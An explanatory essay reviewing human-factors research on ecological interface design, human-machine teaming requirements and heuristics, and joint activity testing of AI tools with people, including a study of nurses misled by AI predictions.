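About 168,000 kJ of heat in 1,000 kg of water gives 40 °C. The same heat in 1,250 kg gives only 32 °C, so the vertical line falls at a lower point on the scale.

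An operator can use the display to narrow down a problem, such as an unexplained drift in temperature. If the diagonal has moved, the operator should look at the water balance. If it hasn't, the trouble is in the heat balance, where the bars show whether too much heat is leaving or too little is arriving, and from which source. If a valve is blocked, its pointer will be at "open" while the flow next to it reads zero.

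The display might also help people learn. It is best to settle the amount of water first, because it affects the temperature but not the other way round. In an experiment with a similar system, most people needed about 12 attempts to discover this. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to discover it sooner if they could watch the diagonal tilt.

### Experiments with DURESS

In a first test, reported in the 1992 article, Vicente and Rasmussen compared the ecological display with a physical display, which showed only the goals and the equipment settings. Experts and novices in the relevant theory used both displays. In each trial they watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the final readings and diagnosed its condition. The plant either worked normally, had a single fault or behaved in ways that broke the laws of physics. Participants got no feedback, no training in diagnosis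 and no hint of which faults to expect, because the experiment was meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar events rather than the use of familiar rules.

Diagnosis was better with the ecological display, mainly among the experts. People who remembered higher-level information well, such as flows and balances, also diagnosed the plant more accurately, while memory for equipment settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. This supports the idea that people need the balances when a fault is new to them. The novices gained less, presumably because they didn't know why heat has to balance and so a leaning line meant little to them.

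The ecological display contained more information than the physical one and drew some of it as shapes. Vicente and Rasmussen attribute the benefit at least partly to the added information. They point out that people remembered less when the same shapes moved in physically impossible ways, so the drawing alone can't explain the benefit. But if the information is what matters, a numerical table of the same balances might have worked nearly as well, and the experiment didn't include one. The participants also only watched the plant, after one practice session with each display.

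A later experiment, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, had people control the plant themselves for six months. They used a new version of the simulation, DURESS II, with either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and non-routine faults. Overall, people with the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. At the end, the groups swapped displays.

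So the advantage doesn't disappear with practice. However, participants differed substantially, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gap between the groups came from the display rather than from who was in each group. Borst, Visser and colleagues ask whether such displays build expertise. They cite six-month studies in which students gained skill and knowledge, but note that those studies reported several limitations.

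### Licensed operators and unanticipated faults

Students running two reservoirs face a very different task from operators in a plant's control room. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto tested an ecological display in more realistic conditions, using a full petrochemical simulator and licensed operators. His results agreed with many of the laboratory findings, according to Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*.

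Lau and colleagues took the approach to nuclear power, using a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six licensed crews took part, all from a plant identical to the simulated one. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results come from one operator in each crew. The operators used three kinds of display:

- The traditional displays were a computer version of the plant's original wall panels.
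- The advanced displays added small trend graphs and some shapes to the traditional diagrams.
- The ecological displays followed the full framework.

Each crew had about seven hours of training and then worked through six scenarios, three with faults that plant procedures covered and three with faults that no procedure could resolve. Experts had decided beforehand what a good response to each scenario would include, and one of them awarded points while watching the operators. Lau and colleagues scored the minutes before the first alarm separately from the half-hour or so that followed.

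| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults covered by procedures | Negligible difference | Negligible difference |
| Unanticipated faults | Ecological displays clearly better | Negligible difference |

This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The displays did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.41). It is therefore unclear whether an ecological display would help a plant whose problems are all covered in the manual. None of the scenarios involved routine operation, so the experiment does not show how the displays affect it.

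The benefit was useful because an operator who notices an unfamiliar fault before the alarm has more time to deal with it. But the theory also predicts better problem-solving after the alarm, which the experiment didn't find. Perhaps by then everyone could find the problem using the alarm displays, which were the same in all three conditions. Or perhaps seeing that a balance has failed helps people notice trouble more than it helps them decide what to do.

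Each operator faced each combination of display and fault type only once, so each average comes from six runs. One or two unusually alert operators could shift it considerably. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores statistically for workload before comparing them. This is debatable, because workload was lower with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional ones. Adjusting for something the displays change can hide part of their effect or exaggerate it.

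In a separate report, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the operators' situation awareness. It was better with the ecological displays in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but not in scenarios covered by procedures. The two findings are consistent, but the second adds little certainty because both come from the same experiment.

Vicente and Rasmussen left open whether their principles would be useful outside process control, but there is also some evidence from other domains. In *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, experienced army officers worked through simulated tactical operations with either an ecological display or a version of an existing one. The ecological display did significantly better on six of seven measures, which included workload and the officers' reports on friendly and enemy forces. Much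 of what matters in a battle depends on people's intentions, so this result is encouraging for domains with few physical laws to display, although it isn't evidence about unanticipated faults.

### When automation does the controlling

In the six-month DURESS experiment, people set the valves themselves. But a person who supervises automation needs one display that shows the limits of the work domain, what the automation is doing within them, and the automation's own limits. On Flight 006, the autopilot reached the limit of how far it could turn the control wheel while the pilots could still use the rudder. A pilot who could see both the autopilot's limits and the aircraft's would have known that the aircraft could still be controlled even though the autopilot was near its limit.

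van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, review displays that they and others have designed for pilots and air traffic controllers. The purpose is rather different from that of a plant display. When something breaks in flight, pilots generally don't try to find out why. They reconfigure the aircraft, manage what they have left and land, and mechanics do the diagnosis. The displays therefore mostly show where the aircraft can go. They develop an old idea of Gibson's, the "field of safe travel", which is the space ahead of a car that the driver can enter without hitting anything.

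One of the displays shows pilots the zone where they could place a turning point and still reach their destination on time. A controller supervising a route-planning program could use a similar display. Suppose an aircraft is 100 nautical miles from a point that it must reach in 15 minutes, and can average at most 480 knots. It can then cover up to 120 miles on the way. The possible turning points fill an ellipse, and halfway along the direct route the aircraft can go as far as 33 miles to either side. The display would draw the ellipse, remove the parts blocked by storms or other traffic, and show the program's route inside what remains.

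The display should also show the limit of the program's search. Suppose the program considers only detours of up to 20 miles, a storm blocks all of them, and the program reports that there is no route. A controller who can see the 20-mile boundary inside the larger ellipse will know that there may be room beyond it. Without that boundary, the controller could assume that the aircraft cannot fly a longer detour.

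Someone supervising several drones can't watch how each one flies. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss Amelink's analysis of uncrewed vehicles with different levels of automation. As automation takes over more of the flying, the operator's display can leave out more flight details and mainly show longer-term matters such as resources. For a drone, the display could show how far it can go before it has to turn back.

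Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second and has 20 minutes of battery. In still air, it can go out 9 km and return. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second on the way out, it can go only 8 km, because it returns at 10 metres per second. A planning program that ignores the wind might send it the full 9 km, and it would run out of battery 1.5 km short of home. A display that used the measured wind would show the planned route crossing the edge of the drone's range, in time for the operator to shorten it. With six drones, the operator could look for the one route that crosses its boundary and leave the others alone.

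A display can reasonably leave out the details of flying only while the automation can handle them. A display of Flight 006's route would have looked fine until the aircraft rolled over, because the autopilot was meant to handle the control wheel. The operator needs some sign that a lower layer is nearing its limits, even if the display normally hides it. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that designers have generally made displays for one time span, either the next few seconds or the next few hours, and that they still had to design displays that combine several. In cockpits, instruments and pilot training are so standardised that a new display must at first be added to the old ones, which gives pilots one more thing to look at.

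The same approach could work for a coding agent, although the constraints would come from the software's purpose instead of physics. In a payment system, for example, the money received should equal the money paid out plus fees and whatever the system still holds. If an agent's edit rounded one fee twice, some orders could be off by a penny even though all the tests passed. A display that ran sample orders through the program and showed the balance would let the programmer see the discrepancy without knowing what to look for. She would still miss any error that didn't affect a balance the display was designed to show.

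### Bad sensors and missing constraints

A balance combines several readings, so one faulty sensor can distort a large part of an ecological display. If 5 kg of water a second enters the 40 °C reservoir but the meter reads 6, the water shape leans as though the reservoir were filling, while the level stays constant. A leak of 1 kg a second would look the same.

The heat shape can separate the two explanations. With the faulty meter, the display counts an extra kilogram of incoming water at 10 °C that doesn't exist, so about 42 kW seems to go missing. With a leak, that kilogram is real and the heater has warmed it to 40 °C before it escapes, so about 168 kW goes missing. The extra readings spread the error but also help the operator trace it, though an operator would need practice to do this. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that only experiments could show how well people cope with imprecise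 data. They also noted that existing sensors can't measure some of the quantities a designer might want to show. Designers can sometimes calculate these from a model, but the display can then be no more accurate than the model.

A constraint that the designer left out could be worse than a noisy one. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments in which people estimated the chances of failure from a diagram of possible causes. People, even technical experts, tended to neglect causes missing from the diagram, and reminding them only partly helped. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with none. Vicente and Rasmussen use these results to criticize conventional displays, but they apply equally to an ecological display with a gap in it. An operator who has learned to trust the two balances may be slower to suspect oil in the water than one who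 never had them. Vicente and Rasmussen came close to saying this in 1990, when they wrote that users of an ecological display have to trust its designer.

### Working up to the line

People who can see exactly where a limit is may work closer to it. A controller who sees that an aircraft can go 33 miles off its direct route and still arrive on time may send it 32 miles off, where previously she would have guessed and stayed within 20. If a headwind then cuts the aircraft's top ground speed from 480 to 460 knots, it will arrive about half a minute late. Working this close to a limit could be fatal if the limit were a mountain rather than an arrival time.

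Working near a limit can be reasonable, as the controller may have avoided a storm that way, but it becomes a problem when the display draws the limit for ideal conditions. Gibson's road diagram allowed for this by marking the car's minimum stopping distance inside the field of safe travel. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a terrain display that likewise allows for the seconds an aircraft needs to pull up before it can climb steadily. A designer could also draw the ellipse for the strongest headwind in the forecast, which at 460 knots would reduce the 33 miles to 28. An experimenter could then test whether people keep a sensible distance from the new line by adding an unexpected gust and counting how often they run out of room.

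### Which displays count as ecological

By 2015 designers had applied the approach in many fields. *Ecological interface design two decades on* (McIlroy and Stanton, 2015) reviewed the applications published since 1992 and found that they varied in how they used the original framework. Its subtitle is a question about what had happened to the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge.

Variation is acceptable because a designer may need only part of a method, but it makes the evidence hard to combine. If a display shows higher-level information but ignores the principle about direct action, a good result may support the analysis of the work domain but not the rest of the method. A bad result could come from the part the designer skipped, so defenders of the approach can easily explain it away. Lau and colleagues raise this problem about earlier research in their own field. Ham and a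 colleague had tested ecological information in a nuclear plant simulator, but without the shapes that the framework normally uses to present it, and with students instead of licensed operators. Their study can therefore help designers decide which information to include, but not whether to present it as a funnel or in a table.

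## Turning the principles into requirements and tests

An organisation that buys a large system usually lists its requirements, then checks the finished product against them. "The automation shall be observable" would be a poor requirement, because the buyer and the builder could argue indefinitely about whether the product met it. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advises US government agencies, saw this problem in military purchasing. People talked about "transparency", but it wasn't clear what the word required of a design.

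McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, describe MITRE's attempt to turn the research into guidance. They screened 76 papers, summarised the 39 that looked most useful, and sorted the advice into ten themes. Four are familiar: observability, predictability, directability and common ground. Another four are directing people's attention, exploring possible solutions together, adapting to the unexpected, and helping people trust the machine the right amount. The last two cover how to present information and how to run the design process.

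### From a theme to a requirement

The MITRE team wrote general requirements under each theme and cited a source for most of them. For example, the requirement that a system show how its activities may evolve comes from Christoffersen and Woods.

The general requirements are deliberately broad. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to adapt them to a particular system. The design team interviews at least three to five people in each job, for about 90 minutes each, and sorts what they say by theme. It then rewrites the relevant requirements in terms of the actual work.

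One general requirement for directability is that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks to achieve operational goals. For a telescope that runs itself, the guide turns this into two specific requirements. The operator must be able to change the telescope's scan pattern and to redirect the automation if it starts to close the dome.

An engineer can check whether these controls exist, which is real progress. But a control buried four menus deep would pass, even if the dome had always shut by the time anyone found it. To test whether people can use the control, the team would have to add conditions and a pass mark, perhaps like this (the numbers are invented):

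*A trained operator who is busy with another instrument shall be able to stop the dome within 10 seconds of its first movement, without cancelling the rest of the night's plan, in at least 19 of 20 trials.*

This version covers more than the control, because the operator has to notice that the dome is moving, which depends on observability, and be able to make a small correction without taking over the whole job. However, 20 trials are so few that a control that works only 85 per cent of the time would pass about 18 per cent of such tests.

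McDermott and colleagues warn that their general requirements may contradict each other, since they don't expect all of them to apply to any one system. But some conflicts can arise within a single system. For example, the automation must not stop operators from exceeding normal limits when they think it necessary, but it must also keep itself safe when it receives incorrect information. If an operator orders the dome to stay open because she wrongly believes the rain has passed, the telescope can't satisfy both requirements, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

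### Assigning tasks in a cockpit

The European Union's SafeTeam project developed guidance for aviation engineers who have little or no training in human factors. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) applies observability, predictability and directability from coactive design to the step where designers decide who does what.

The designers first break the present work into tasks and subtasks. They then redraw this breakdown to include the new assistant, guided by seven principles. For example, people and machines should share their status and intentions, and a person should be able to direct the machine. Finally, for each affected task, they write down what could go wrong and what might prevent it.

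One of the project's assistants warns pilots about unstable approaches, such as when an aircraft nears the runway too fast or off its proper path. The crew should then normally go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The table gives part of the project's worked example.

| Task | What could go wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an unstable approach | A false alarm leads to an unnecessary go-around, which has risks of its own. A missed one makes a dangerous approach seem safe. | To be decided |
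| Monitor speed, track and descent | The monitoring pilot becomes complacent. Limits that are too strict produce nuisance alerts. | Recurring training; suitable alert limits |
| Announce the plan to the other pilot | The message is unclear or misleading. | Training; standard terminology |

The exercise is useful because it connects tasks that designers might otherwise consider separately. For example, the assistant only makes a prediction, but the prediction changes how carefully a pilot watches the speed. The most serious risk has no remedy yet, and the remedy for complacency is training. Woods and Sarter's work on cockpit displays gives little reason to think that telling pilots to stay alert will help much. To choose suitable alert limits, designers need to know what crews do when the assistant is wrong, so they cannot take the limits from a table.

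The SafeTeam Consortium hoped the method would give designers 80 per cent of the benefit of fuller methods for 20 per cent of the effort. The developers refined it while working on the cockpit assistant and another assistant for air traffic controllers. In September 2023, they described the final version as untested.

They also pointed out that any such analysis can become outdated, because managers tend to give people more to do when a machine saves them effort. A pilot who had time to check the assistant's predictions when the designers drew up the table may not have time two years later.

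### Checking a design by inspection

Evaluators can also inspect a design against a list of heuristics, or rules of thumb. In July 2017, MITRE tried a list based on its themes on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles. The prototype showed well how far its planning had got. But it sometimes started a plan by itself without showing why, and it let a vehicle with a failed sensor carry on until the operator noticed. A designer can act on comments like these. The evaluators also learned to ask questions in an interview, because people's written answers got shorter and less useful as the questionnaire went on.

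Researchers at Ohio State University have taken this approach further. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) thought that forty years of cognitive systems engineering had achieved little on a large scale, partly because researchers hadn't put their advice into language that designers could use. They drew up ten requirements for machines from a review of 120 articles and called the list partial and preliminary. The group then revised the list over two rounds of trials and expanded it to fourteen heuristics. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) organize the heuristics by what people and machines need to do together.

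| Joint work | Heuristics, in brief |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make signals easy to notice and tell apart; arrange data so that events form visible patterns |
| Making sense of them | Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the real situation; show data in context |
| Adapting | Intervene no more forcefully than necessary; defer to people; let people take on more or less of the work |
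| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explain how the machine works in general; explain its current decision; make its modes clear; make its next actions predictable; reveal when it has the situation wrong |

The last of these is probably the most demanding, because a machine often can't detect that it has misread the situation. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which may treat a clear road as full of obstacles. If the screen shows only the car's map, the passenger sees the same false obstacles there. The designer has to show the machine's interpretation next to other evidence so a person can spot the mismatch.

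For the heuristic about force, they rank the ways a machine can influence someone. The mildest are displaying data neutrally and highlighting part of it. More forceful ones include recommending something, interrupting, blocking the person's work until some condition is met, and taking over. They count every tool that filters information or draws inferences, which includes all AI, as at least moderately forceful, because a misleading intervention does more damage the more forceful it is.

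One heuristic for making machines defer to people is that a system must always allow an override. The example given is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Two crashes killed 346 people. But the heuristic would also count against the hard limits on Airbus airliners, which stop pilots from stalling the aircraft. An evaluator can use the heuristic to find such a limit, but still has to judge whether the limit is a good idea.

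Practitioners in design or human factors tested the list of heuristics in two rounds. In the first, eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs. After the researchers revised the list, thirteen others each used it to evaluate two technologies. They scored every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), explained their scores and commented on the wording. The researchers then revised the list again.

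These rounds tested whether evaluators could understand and use the heuristics, not whether people work better with a machine that scores well. Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. One way to do this would be to have evaluators score several versions of the same tool, then test whether the scores predict how well people perform with each version.

### When people have to step in

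Companies that run large websites and online services rely heavily on automation, and they publish reports when things go wrong. The VOID collects these reports and makes them public so that others can learn from the failures (*A Tale of A Near Miss*). Its head, Courtney Nash, examined the part automation played and reports that people had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents she analysed (*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, 2024).

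In these incidents, automation sometimes detected the problem, contributed to it, got in the way of the repair or formed part of the solution. One of Nash's search terms, "retry storm", describes automation making a problem worse. A service slows down, the programs that depend on it automatically resend their failed requests, as they were designed to, and the extra requests overload the service further.

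The 75 per cent figure depends on how Nash selected the reports. She searched more than 10,000 for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "alerting", which left 459, and kept 189 after reading and coding them. Companies don't usually publish a report when automation fixes a fault before any customer notices, so the successes are mostly missing. If the same companies' automation had also fixed 1,000 other faults unnoticed, people would have intervened in about 142 of 1,189 cases, or 12 per cent. Some of the search terms also favour incidents that involve people, since alerts are usually meant to call somebody.

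So the analysis can't establish how often automation fails. But it is good evidence that when automation is involved in a failure serious enough to write about, people often have to finish the job. They need to be able to work out what the automation has done and take over from it, which is also one of MITRE's general requirements. Nash ended her talk to software engineers with the ten challenges from Klein, Woods and their colleagues.

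### Testing people and machine together

Incident reports arrive after the damage. Morey, Michael Rayo and Woods developed joint activity testing to find such failures before an organisation puts a machine to use. They describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an essay published by AI Frontiers. Applied to SafeTeam's cockpit assistant, a test might go as follows:

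1. *Choose cases across the range of the machine's performance.* The testers run the assistant on recorded approaches whose outcome they already know. They pick some that it predicted well, some where its prediction was middling, and some where it was badly wrong, such as an approach that it called stable and that then became unstable.
2. *Measure people with and without the machine.* Crews fly these approaches in a simulator, sometimes with the assistant and sometimes without. No crew should fly the same approach twice, because they would remember how it ended.
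3. *Report each band of cases separately.* The testers might count how many crews went around in time when the assistant was right, when it was middling and when it was wrong.

The results would help designers choose the remedy, which SafeTeam left undecided. If crews usually notice a bad approach when the assistant fails to warn them, the designers can concentrate on reducing false alarms. If crews land from bad approaches that they would have abandoned without the assistant, the designers have to change the assistant or how it presents its predictions.

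Asking the crews whether the assistant helped isn't enough. The essay cites a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The tools have changed since, but people may still misjudge how much a tool helps them. MITRE's interviews have the same weakness, though they are still a good way to find out what operators need.

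### What an average can hide

The bands have to stay separate because a good average can hide a rare but severe failure. In the invented example below, a hospital tests a warning tool on 10,000 patients. The tool does well on 90% of them and badly on 2%.

| Tool's performance | Patients | Mistakes by nurses alone | Mistakes by nurses with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9,000 | 1,800 | 900 |
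| Middling | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| Poor | 200 | 20 | 160 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,980 | 1,220 |

The tool reduces mistakes by 38 per cent overall. But among the 200 patients in the bottom band, whom nurses working alone found easy, mistakes rise from 20 to 160. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would probably buy the tool.

The hospital might still be right to buy the tool. With the tool, there are 900 fewer mistakes in the top band and 140 more in the bottom one, so it does more harm than good only if a bottom-band mistake is more than about six and a half times as harmful as a top-band one. That could easily be true if most top-band mistakes are unnecessary visits to patients who are fine, while bottom-band mistakes are emergencies that nobody attends. The hospital needs the separate figures to work this out.

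The example also shows why testers should choose the cases deliberately. If they picked 100 patients at random, they would expect only two from the bottom band, and there would be a 13 per cent chance of getting none. But a test that includes many poor cases does not reflect the ordinary mix of patients, so the hospital also needs to know how common each band is on its own wards to estimate the tool's overall effect.

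### Nurses and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods published their largest reported test in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each of whom reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. For each patient, participants rated their concern from 1 to 10. A good judge would give high ratings to patients who turned out to need emergency attention and low ratings to the others. The experiment had four conditions:

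- no help from AI
- a percentage from the AI, predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- a display of the patient's vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants' judgement was 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

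Performance can fall by more than 100 per cent on this measure because the researchers compare the change in people's concern with how well they distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If an accurate prediction makes their judgement 60 per cent better, their concern for an emergency patient rises by 1.8 points, to 8.8. If a misleading prediction makes their judgement 100 per cent worse, their concern falls by three points, to 4, the same as for a patient who is fine. At 120 per cent worse, their concern falls to 3.4, so they are less worried about the emergency patient than about the one who is fine. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many more mistakes people made.

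The losses were larger than the gains, but an average could still look good. If every case were either a gain of 60 per cent or a loss of 108 per cent, the midpoints of the two ranges, the average would be positive as long as fewer than about 36 per cent of the predictions were misleading.

Separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm would have been a poor guide to how well they worked together on some cases. The algorithm struggled with cases that nurses found easy by themselves, which might have suggested that the nurses could catch its mistakes. But when those cases came with a misleading prediction, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse. The invented figures in the bottom band of the table follow the same pattern.

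The researchers report that participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They think the AI changed how participants thought about the patient, rather than causing them to stop trying or knowingly leave the decision to the machine. Ratings are limited evidence for this, because a nurse who defers to the tool may give the same number as one who sees the patient differently. The difference matters to a designer because a reminder that the decision is hers might help a nurse who is deferring, but won't help one who believes she has already made up her own mind.

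Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. This gives little support to the idea that showing people the relevant data will protect them from a bad prediction. However, the AI also chose what to mark, so an algorithm that misses a slow rise in heart rate may also fail to highlight it.

Annotations without a prediction had an effect similar to the prediction's, but smaller. This fits the Ohio State heuristic about force, since highlighting data is a milder intervention than stating a conclusion. But annotations also help less when they are right. Whether a hospital should prefer them depends on how often the predictions mislead, which this experiment wasn't designed to measure.

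### How far the nursing result goes

About 97 per cent of the participants were students, and only 12 were licensed nurses. The AI Frontiers essay argues that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from AI or recover from its mistakes. If that is right, the reliance on students matters less, but 12 nurses are too few to confirm the claim in this experiment. A nurse who has seen hundreds of patients deteriorate might trust her own reading of the vital signs more than a student would. The most useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with experienced nurses.

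The cases were also historical. On a ward, a nurse who is unsure can look at the patient, take another reading, ask a colleague or come back in twenty minutes, and any of these might expose a misleading prediction. But she may also have several other patients and constant alarms, leaving her less time to question the tool. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

It also did not measure what happened to patients, because the outcomes were already fixed. A low rating matters only if it delays treatment. Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce for newer systems too. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews systems that can act with some independence. Of the 13 reports that met its criteria, only two evaluated nurses and AI working together live, and the review found no established lasting benefit to patients.

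Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that testing AI together with people is currently the only reliable way to predict how the two will perform in the real world, and they offer joint activity testing as one method. A hospital could also introduce a tool in a few wards first and compare the results. Such a trial would measure real outcomes, but it might take years to include enough misleading predictions, and patients would be at risk in the meantime. A joint activity test can present those predictions on the first day without endangering anyone, so it makes sense to run one before a trial and use the results to decide what to monitor.

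The researchers accept that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm alone. In the nursing experiment, 462 participants produced about 4,600 ratings, whereas a computer could run the algorithm on that many cases without recruiting anyone. The method also takes expertise, and the researchers are developing software and a simpler analysis to make the method easier to use.

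The cost of testing is a bigger problem if the supplier keeps updating the tool, since a new version may mislead people on different patients. Repeating the whole test for each version would be impractical. A hospital could instead keep a large set of past cases, run every new version on them automatically, and repeat the test with nurses only when the serious errors affect a new kind of patient. The automatic runs would miss any change that affects people without affecting accuracy, such as a new colour that makes a percentage look more certain, so changes to the display would also need a test with people.
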